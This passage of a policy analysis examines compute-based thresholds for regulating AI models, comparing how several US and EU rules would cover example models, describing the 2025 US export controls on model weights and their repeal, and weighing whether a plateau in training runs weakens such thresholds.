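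Practical problems can outweigh a trigger's good fit. A developer can't follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that the law covers it. The developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. It also matters who checks whether a trigger has been met. The group cites an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and very little visible compliance followed. Outsiders can sometimes repeat an evaluation, whereas checking a compute total may require monitoring the developer's chips.

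### Three models under seven rules

The following three cases all assume a price of $2 per chip-hour:

- A large company trains an efficient model with 5×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $70 million. The company earns billions of dollars from AI and spends billions on research, but has never trained a model above 10^26.
- A start-up trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $170 million. It has no revenue but spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and development.
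- A small company distils a model from another developer's frontier model, using 5×10^24 FLOP at a cost of $7 million. It earns and spends less than $50 million a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach appears with an illustrative limit of $1 billion a year.

| Rule | Large company's efficient model | Start-up's model | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: above 10^25, or designated | Covered | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it |
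| SB 53: above 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered, with basic duties | Not covered |
| SB 1047: above 10^26 and $100 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| New York's 2025 bill: as SB 1047, or distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million | Not a frontier model | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Michigan's HB 4668: $100 million a year and $5 million on one model | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
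| Company-based: $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework: above 10^25, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The distilled model is the hardest to cover. New York dropped the clause that would have covered it automatically, and the Commission would first have to notice it. Coverage can also depend on who distills the model. If the large company had made the same $7 million model, Michigan's bill and a company-based law would both have covered it.

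If the start-up spent $800 million a year instead of $1.2 billion, the last two rules would not cover it, even though its model is the largest of the three. A law that applied to any model above 10^26 or any company spending more than $1 billion would cover the start-up at either budget, along with the large company. If the law also included a power of designation, it could cover the distilled model too.

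A law that applied whenever any one of the three triggers was met would also cover many harmless models, because it would include everything a large developer makes. The law could therefore impose light duties on all covered developers and require Illinois-style audits only for companies whose models do well on tests of dangerous abilities.

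## Compute-based export controls on model weights in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

Laws such as SB 53 use training compute to decide which developers must report on their models. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration also used it to decide which models companies could export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, dealt mainly with AI chip exports. It also contained the first US export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

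The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Its compute threshold would have risen as openly published models improved.

### What needed a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology that may require an export licence. The diffusion rule added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Unless an exception applied, a company needed a licence to send these weights from the United States to any other country, or from one foreign country to another. Foreign customers could still use the model over the internet, because remote access doesn't give them the weights.

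The Bureau of Industry and Security considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It left out models trained with less than 10^26 operations because companies already stored their weights worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

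The count of training operations included pretraining and all later training, and the Bureau gave the 6ND formula as an example of how to calculate it. The Bureau treated synthetic data much more strictly than the EU did. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

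The example model's teacher wrote one trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens, or 6.7%, so the teacher would have added nothing. If it had written two trillion, or 13%, the total after pretraining would have been:

1.8×10^25 + 4×10^24 + 1.2×10^26 = 1.42×10^26 FLOP

The first term is pretraining, the second is generating the teacher's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. Under the EU's rules, the same model's total would be 2.2×10^25. Splitting the text generation among several secret teachers would not have avoided the problem, because the developer would still have had to count the largest teacher's training.

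### Destinations and foreign-made weights

The treatment of an export depended mainly on where the recipient was headquartered. The Bureau listed the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

| Recipient | Treatment of weights covered by 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Company headquartered in a listed country, storing the weights there or in most other countries | No licence needed if the facility met set security conditions |
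| Company headquartered anywhere else | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
| Any facility in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo | Licence needed, with no exception available |

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad. US export law could already apply to foreign goods made with American technology, and the Bureau extended it to weights by treating advanced chips as a major component of the "plant" that makes them. If a French company had trained a model in France with 2×10^26 operations, on chips subject to US export rules, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian company. The US government would normally have refused. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have exempted it.

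The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this reach by arguing that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. It also warned American cloud companies to take care when training such a model for a subsidiary of a company from an unlisted country, since the subsidiary might pass the weights to its parent.

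### A line that rose with open models

Published weights were exempt regardless of training compute. The Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had built leading translation tools on them.

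The Bureau then reasoned that if anyone can download a good model, nobody has a reason to steal a worse one. It therefore exempted closed models that took fewer operations than a moving number, called M here. M is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods and judging capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In effect:

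Controlled level = the larger of 10^26 and M

An exporter could use official guidance, or any technical opinions issued by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, to check whether its model was exempt. It could also ask the Bureau to decide.

A company that trained an open model further and kept the new weights secret had an allowance before the control applied:

Allowance = the larger of 2.5×10^25 and M ÷ 4

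These figures come from the regulation itself. The explanation in front of it gives 2×10^25, apparently by mistake.

Suppose the best open model took 9×10^25 operations to train with the most efficient published methods. M is then below 10^26, so the controlled level is 10^26 and the allowance is 2.5×10^25. If another developer later publishes a better model that takes 1.6×10^26 operations, the controlled level rises to 1.6×10^26 and the allowance to 4×10^25.

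| Closed model | Total operations | Before the second open model | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 1.2×10^26 | Controlled | Exempt |
| Trained from scratch | 2×10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| First open model plus 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |
| First open model plus 3×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 | Controlled | Exempt |
| Second open model plus 3×10^25 | 1.9×10^26 | Does not exist yet | Exempt |
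| Second open model plus 5×10^25 | 2.1×10^26 | Does not exist yet | Controlled |

The allowance of 2.5×10^25 FLOP would have covered a lot of reinforcement learning. The example model's reinforcement learning took 3.2×10^24 FLOP when the developer kept every attempt, and the allowance was nearly eight times that. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the exemption as covering "a relatively small amount" of extra training. The number of operations was relatively small, but the gain in capability could have been large.

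### Where operations and capability came apart

The Bureau explained the moving threshold as an exemption for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". However, the regulation compares the number of training operations, and a model trained with more operations is not always more powerful.

A closed developer whose secret methods are six times as efficient as the published ones could use 5×10^25 operations to train a model that would take 3×10^26 with published methods. The model would be well ahead of both open models in the example, but it would have been exempt throughout.

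An efficient open model creates the opposite problem. If published methods let an open model match the best closed models with only 3×10^25 training operations, M is 3×10^25 and the controlled level stays at 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even if it were no better than the open one.

The Bureau also specified that M should not decrease with algorithmic improvements, to give exporters certainty. Suppose M stands at 1.6×10^26 operations and published methods then become three times as efficient. A company using the new methods could train a model with 1.5×10^26 operations, equivalent to 4.5×10^26 under the old ones, and export it freely. A company planning a long training run would have valued that certainty, but it meant that the control became weaker with every improvement in methods.

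### What a mistake costs

If an export control misses a model and a hostile government obtains the weights, no later rule can retrieve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for presuming that it would refuse export licenses. A terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could permanently use all of the model's capabilities, and having the weights also makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards. By contrast, if SB 53 misses a dangerous model, the public goes without a report, but California can later widen the law and the developer can then publish one.

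NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had similarly argued in its 2024 report on open models that a developer that publishes weights can't withdraw access or moderate how people use them. Taking the files off a website doesn't help much, because people who have downloaded them can keep sharing copies. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

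The Bureau could have lowered its 10^26 threshold much faster than California can lower its own, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to propose a regulation and take comments first. But the change would have come too late to control any weights already abroad.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below the diffusion rule's 10^26 threshold. The company could therefore have stored their weights abroad without obtaining a 4E091 licence or meeting the rule's security conditions. Other export restrictions, such as those on weapons-related uses, could still have applied.

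Anthropic would still have had reason not to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable property. The licence requirement wouldn't have stopped a thief either. The control would mainly have affected where companies kept copies of their weights and how well they guarded them. For models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would have left both decisions to the company.

Wrongly covering a harmless model also hurts its developer more under this rule than under a transparency law such as SB 53. The developer could lose a foreign customer or a data-centre site, whereas SB 53 would mostly require it to write reports.

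### The case against the rule

The partner list included only ten of the EU's 27 members. It left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, so a company headquartered in either would have faced a presumption of denial for weights above the compute threshold. The chip provisions were a heavier burden. For most countries outside the list, ordinary licensing capped chip exports at 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for more. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

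The weight controls by themselves would have affected very few exports, since Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 in May 2026. That weakens the complaint about the burden of 4E091, but it also means the entry would have protected few models.

Critics could also argue that open models would soon have made the control pointless. In summer 2026, a Chinese model matched the top American systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. That summer, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter, posted on Microsoft's website (2026), asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open models. They argue that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem spreading through every sector and should not be measured by a single frontier model.

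The diffusion rule would not have restricted those models. Oddly, a developer could have published a model's weights worldwide, including in China, but would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to one company in Warsaw.

The argument from open models is strong where they have caught up with closed ones. If closed models lead by even several months, a control can still provide time. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted that time to learn what each generation of models could do and to develop protections before their weights spread. NTIA likewise regarded the most advanced closed models as a leading indicator of what open models would later be able to do. However, 4E091 would have protected this lead only when it came from training runs above 10^26 operations.

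### Withdrawal, and US policy in December 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither objection concerned the use of training compute as a measure. The administration promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

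The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new controls on chips. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091. Neither the firm's list of the main changes nor the Bureau's own summary includes a new control on weights.

As of December 2026, the United States has no export control specific to model weights and no training-compute threshold for exporting them. General restrictions on particular recipients and uses can still apply.

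The new rule does set a compute threshold, but for hardware. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country remote access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

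At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about one year to perform 10^25. The 12-million threshold therefore covers access to far less computing power than a company would need to train a model above the old 10^26 threshold in a reasonable time. It applies whether the customer uses the chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, so moving compute from one use to another doesn't weaken it. The rule restricts what Chinese companies can do with American chips but doesn't cover an American company's decision to store its own weights abroad. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12-million threshold to be one of the main issues.

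## Whether a plateau makes a threshold steadier or less relevant

The diffusion rule did not let its threshold fall when algorithms improved. That gave exporters certainty, but the control would have weakened every year. Any fixed compute threshold involves the same trade-off once training runs stop growing.

A threshold is stable if the group of developers it covers changes slowly and predictably. It is valid if the models it covers are the ones that pose the risk. A law that applied only to AI companies founded before 2020 would be very stable, but it would miss every dangerous model from a newer company.

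A threshold becomes less stable as training runs grow, because more models exceed it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. A plateau in the largest runs would remove much of that increase, though falling chip prices would still let new companies reach the thresholds. Whether a threshold remains valid depends on how much capability developers get from each operation, which can change quickly even while run sizes stay the same.

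### Three developers over two years

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach with today's methods, and three developers each have a model:

- a leading company, which used 2×10^26 FLOP
- the example model's developer, which used 2.1×10^25 FLOP including simple reinforcement learning
- a start-up, which used 4×10^24 FLOP

Only the leading company's model has the capability today. California's threshold classifies all three models correctly, and the EU's also covers the example model. The table shows four possible situations two years from now. Any improvement in methods is sixfold a year, and any growth in training runs is fourfold a year.

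| What happens | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Has the capability but is below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stay the same size while methods improve | Leading company, example developer | Leading company | Example developer, start-up |
| Reinforcement learning grows to match pretraining | Leading company, example developer | Leading company | Perhaps the example developer |
| Gains come mainly from inference | Leading company, example developer | Leading company | Both others, for users who can pay |
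| Runs grow again and methods improve | All three | Leading company, example developer | Start-up |

### Runs stop growing while methods improve

If methods improved but training runs stayed the same size, the example developer would reach the capability in about ten months and the start-up in about 22. Neither would cross a new threshold. California's law would cover the same company throughout, and after two years it would not cover two of the three dangerous models. At Nesov's threefold rate of improvement, the example developer would need 17 months and the start-up almost three years.

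These figures assume that everyone gains equally from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations improve efficiency more in larger runs. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If new methods multiplied the leading company's efficiency by six each year but the start-up's by only three, the leading company's advantage in effective compute would double every year, and compute would remain a fairly good guide to who is ahead.

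Companies also keep their best methods secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a lower threshold might affect it more than most of them. If that is right, then among developers with equally capable models, the threshold is most likely to miss the ones with the best methods.

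A plateau also makes the threshold less steady if it settles close to it. If a company's training runs vary between 9×10^25 and 1.1×10^26 FLOP, California would require a transparency report for some of its models but not for others that are similarly capable. The company could also deliberately stay below the threshold with little effect on performance. Under the 2020 scaling law, training with 9.5×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.05×10^26 raises the loss by only about 0.5%.

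### Reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining

If the example developer's reinforcement learning compute grew to match its pretraining compute, the total would reach 3.6×10^25 FLOP and stay there. Developers already more than halfway to a threshold would produce one wave of newly covered models, and then the covered group would stabilize again.

The threshold would become somewhat more valid, because the total would include much more of the compute used to teach a model to reason. It would still miss companies that train small models on the results. It is uncertain whether the example model would gain the dangerous capability, since the extra reinforcement learning would have to improve it as much as a nearly fivefold increase in training compute would.

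Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute, which in this scenario would leave out half the total. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pretraining, that later training used little compute, and that companies fine-tune the same model too often for regulators to recount it each time. But they also suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. If danger starts at 10^26, the threshold would then be 10^25, which covers the example developer in all four scenarios.

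More reinforcement learning also makes the total depend more on which compute a law counts. In the earlier example, the total was 2.0×10^25 FLOP if the law counted only parameter updates and 2.8×10^25 if it also counted ten attempts for every one the developer kept. Once reinforcement learning matches pretraining, those totals rise to 3.2×10^25 and 7.7×10^25. For a developer that used 3×10^25 for pretraining and the same proportion of reinforcement learning, the totals would be 5.3×10^25 and 1.3×10^26, on opposite sides of California's threshold. SB 53 has no rule on discarded attempts, so this developer could not be sure whether the law covered its model.

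### Gains come mainly from inference

If developers stopped training larger models and improved results mainly through longer reasoning, training compute totals would not change, so both thresholds would be as stable as they could be.

By Ord's rule of thumb, the start-up's model needs about a hundred times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, while the example model needs twelve times. If the price of running a given model fell threefold a year, then in two years a hundred times the usual inference would cost about eleven times what the usual amount costs today. Some models, though, would stop improving before inference had increased a hundredfold.

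The threshold also covers the wrong party in this scenario, because the customer decides how much inference to buy. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for identifying potentially capable models, but not enough to govern what happens after training. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's version of the essay, Ord expects heavy inference in deployment to reduce both the impact of the first human-level models and the need for power-intensive data centres. Regulators would then find a dangerous capability harder to locate.

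The leading company could use more inference too, so the threshold would still cover the most capable model.

### Pretraining runs grow again

If runs grow fourfold a year while methods improve sixfold, the example developer reaches the dangerous capability in about six months. It crosses 10^26 FLOP after about 13 and a half months, so California's law does not cover its model for between seven and eight months. If runs stay the same size, the model remains uncovered indefinitely. Growth in run size makes the threshold less stable because more developers cross it, but it also shortens the time each dangerous model goes uncovered.

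The start-up's model would pass the EU threshold after eight months, before it gained the dangerous capability at about one year. It wouldn't cross 10^26 until four months into the third year.

Growth may resume more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers will check the returns on each investment before making the next, and that larger projects take longer to prepare. If training compute only doubled each year, California's law would not cover the example developer's model for about 19 months. Longer preparation would at least give regulators more notice of which developers were about to cross the threshold.

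### Hooker's critique and the replies

The usual objection to a threshold during a plateau is that compute no longer tracks risk. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship was already uncertain and changing quickly while runs were still growing. Sara Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and Cohere's own paper on thresholds draws on her essay.

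Hooker points out that fixed cut-offs work well for things that hardly change over time. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, because the distribution of birth weights will be much the same in ten years. The relationship between compute and performance changes much faster. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A plateau could make the size of training runs almost as steady as birth weights, but it would not stop the relationship between compute and performance from changing, which was Hooker's concern.

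No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. By July 2024, a model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times as much training compute as the threshold President Biden's order set for biological models. Hooker did not think that models like it clearly posed more risk than earlier ones. A FLOP count also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training.

Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters instead of training compute. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B with about 4% as many parameters. But Llama-3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so it took about 19% as much compute by the 6ND formula. Llama-3 still clearly did better with less compute, though both models were well below the EU threshold.

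Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks a threshold's role as a first filter before closer tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, adds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but a poor one to the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never gets the later tests. If a threshold covers 60% of dangerous models and the tests detect 90% of those, regulators find 54% of all dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise that only to 60%. Transformer's observation has also become less reliable, since o3 outscored the larger GPT-4.5.

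Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that moves to select the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several risk measures. The EU's threshold for risk of poverty is also relative, set at 60% of median income. If developers released 200 notable models in a year, regulators would examine 10 to 20 of them, whether or not training runs were growing. The index could also include capability tests, which would make the selection more valid.

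However, a developer could not know before training whether its model would rank in the top 10%, because its rank would depend on what others released. The number of covered models would also depend on which models counted towards the total. Including 1,800 minor models would raise the number examined to between 100 and 200.

### Caputo's case for better information

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo focused less on finding a better compute threshold than on what regulators would need once developers could use other methods to pass the "pretraining frontier", the level of capability they can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. Existing rules rely on the cost of reaching that frontier as a bottleneck that governments can use to monitor developers, control them and exclude some from the technology. Caputo expected that regulators would then need more information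 about what goes into a model and more capacity to interpret it.

In 2026, neither California nor the public had Anthropic's figures until the company chose to publish them. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in doing so. A regulator that knew how each company divided its compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments could tell which of the four scenarios was happening.

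The need for more regulatory capacity is harder to meet. A small regulator can compare a model's training compute with 10^26 operations, but it needs specialists to judge whether a change in reinforcement learning has made the model dangerous. Caputo's approach would make regulation more valid, but the quality of that regulation would depend on hiring and funding, which can change from year to year.

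### How much error each duty tolerates

How much a mistake matters depends on what the law requires of covered developers.

| Duty | If the law covers a harmless model | If the law misses a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | The developer does some extra paperwork | The public learns about the danger later |
| Pay for an outside audit | A small developer may struggle with the cost | Weak safeguards may go unnoticed |
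| Get a licence before release | Customers wait for a useful model | The developer can release it unchecked |
| Do not train above the threshold | Nobody gets the model | The ban fails at its purpose |

SB 53 mostly requires publication and reporting, so it can tolerate a lot of error. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence for later laws: companies manage the risks and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims. A few missing reports would do that plan little harm. But if the missing reports mostly concern efficient models, legislators will learn least about the change that is making their threshold outdated.

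Heim and Koessler's defence of a crude first filter holds well for duties like these. For stricter duties, they advise setting the threshold higher, all else being equal, so that only a few companies bear the burden. A plateau undermines that advice. In the first scenario, raising a licensing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would exempt the example developer from licensing, even though its model would have the dangerous capability after ten months.

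Hooker's critique applies most strongly to bans and international agreements. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried about Plan A, a proposal to let developers publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 16,000 H100 chips six months at 40% of their peak speed. If methods improved sixfold a year, about 450 chips could do the equivalent work two years later. Inspectors would then have far more clusters to find, and missing one could defeat the agreement even if the threshold stayed steady.

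### Whether compute still identifies the right companies

Training compute may remain a good way to identify the companies that matter even after it stops identifying their most dangerous models. If Nesov is right that Anthropic's largest models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, California's threshold has identified the right company but missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

This will probably continue for a while. Companies with a lot of compute can run more experiments, which is how they find better methods, and Davidson's argument suggests that they also gain more from many of those methods. Chips not used for a large pretraining run can go to reinforcement learning or inference. A company that leads in one of these areas can often afford to invest in the others.

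But a single-run threshold identifies such a company only if it trains at least one very large model, which Kaplan thinks may become unnecessary. A company that trains ten models in a year with 5×10^25 FLOP each uses 5×10^26 FLOP in total, five times California's threshold, but none of its models crosses that threshold. A company-based trigger that used the yearly total would cover this company.

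Even a yearly total would miss a start-up that makes a dangerous model cheaply by training on a larger model's outputs. That gap may be acceptable in a law that requires companies to publish reports, if another rule lets regulators add the start-up later, but it would not be acceptable in a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. During a plateau, the power to replace the measure would be more useful than lowering the number from 10^26 to 10^25, which would still rank models by the size of their training runs.
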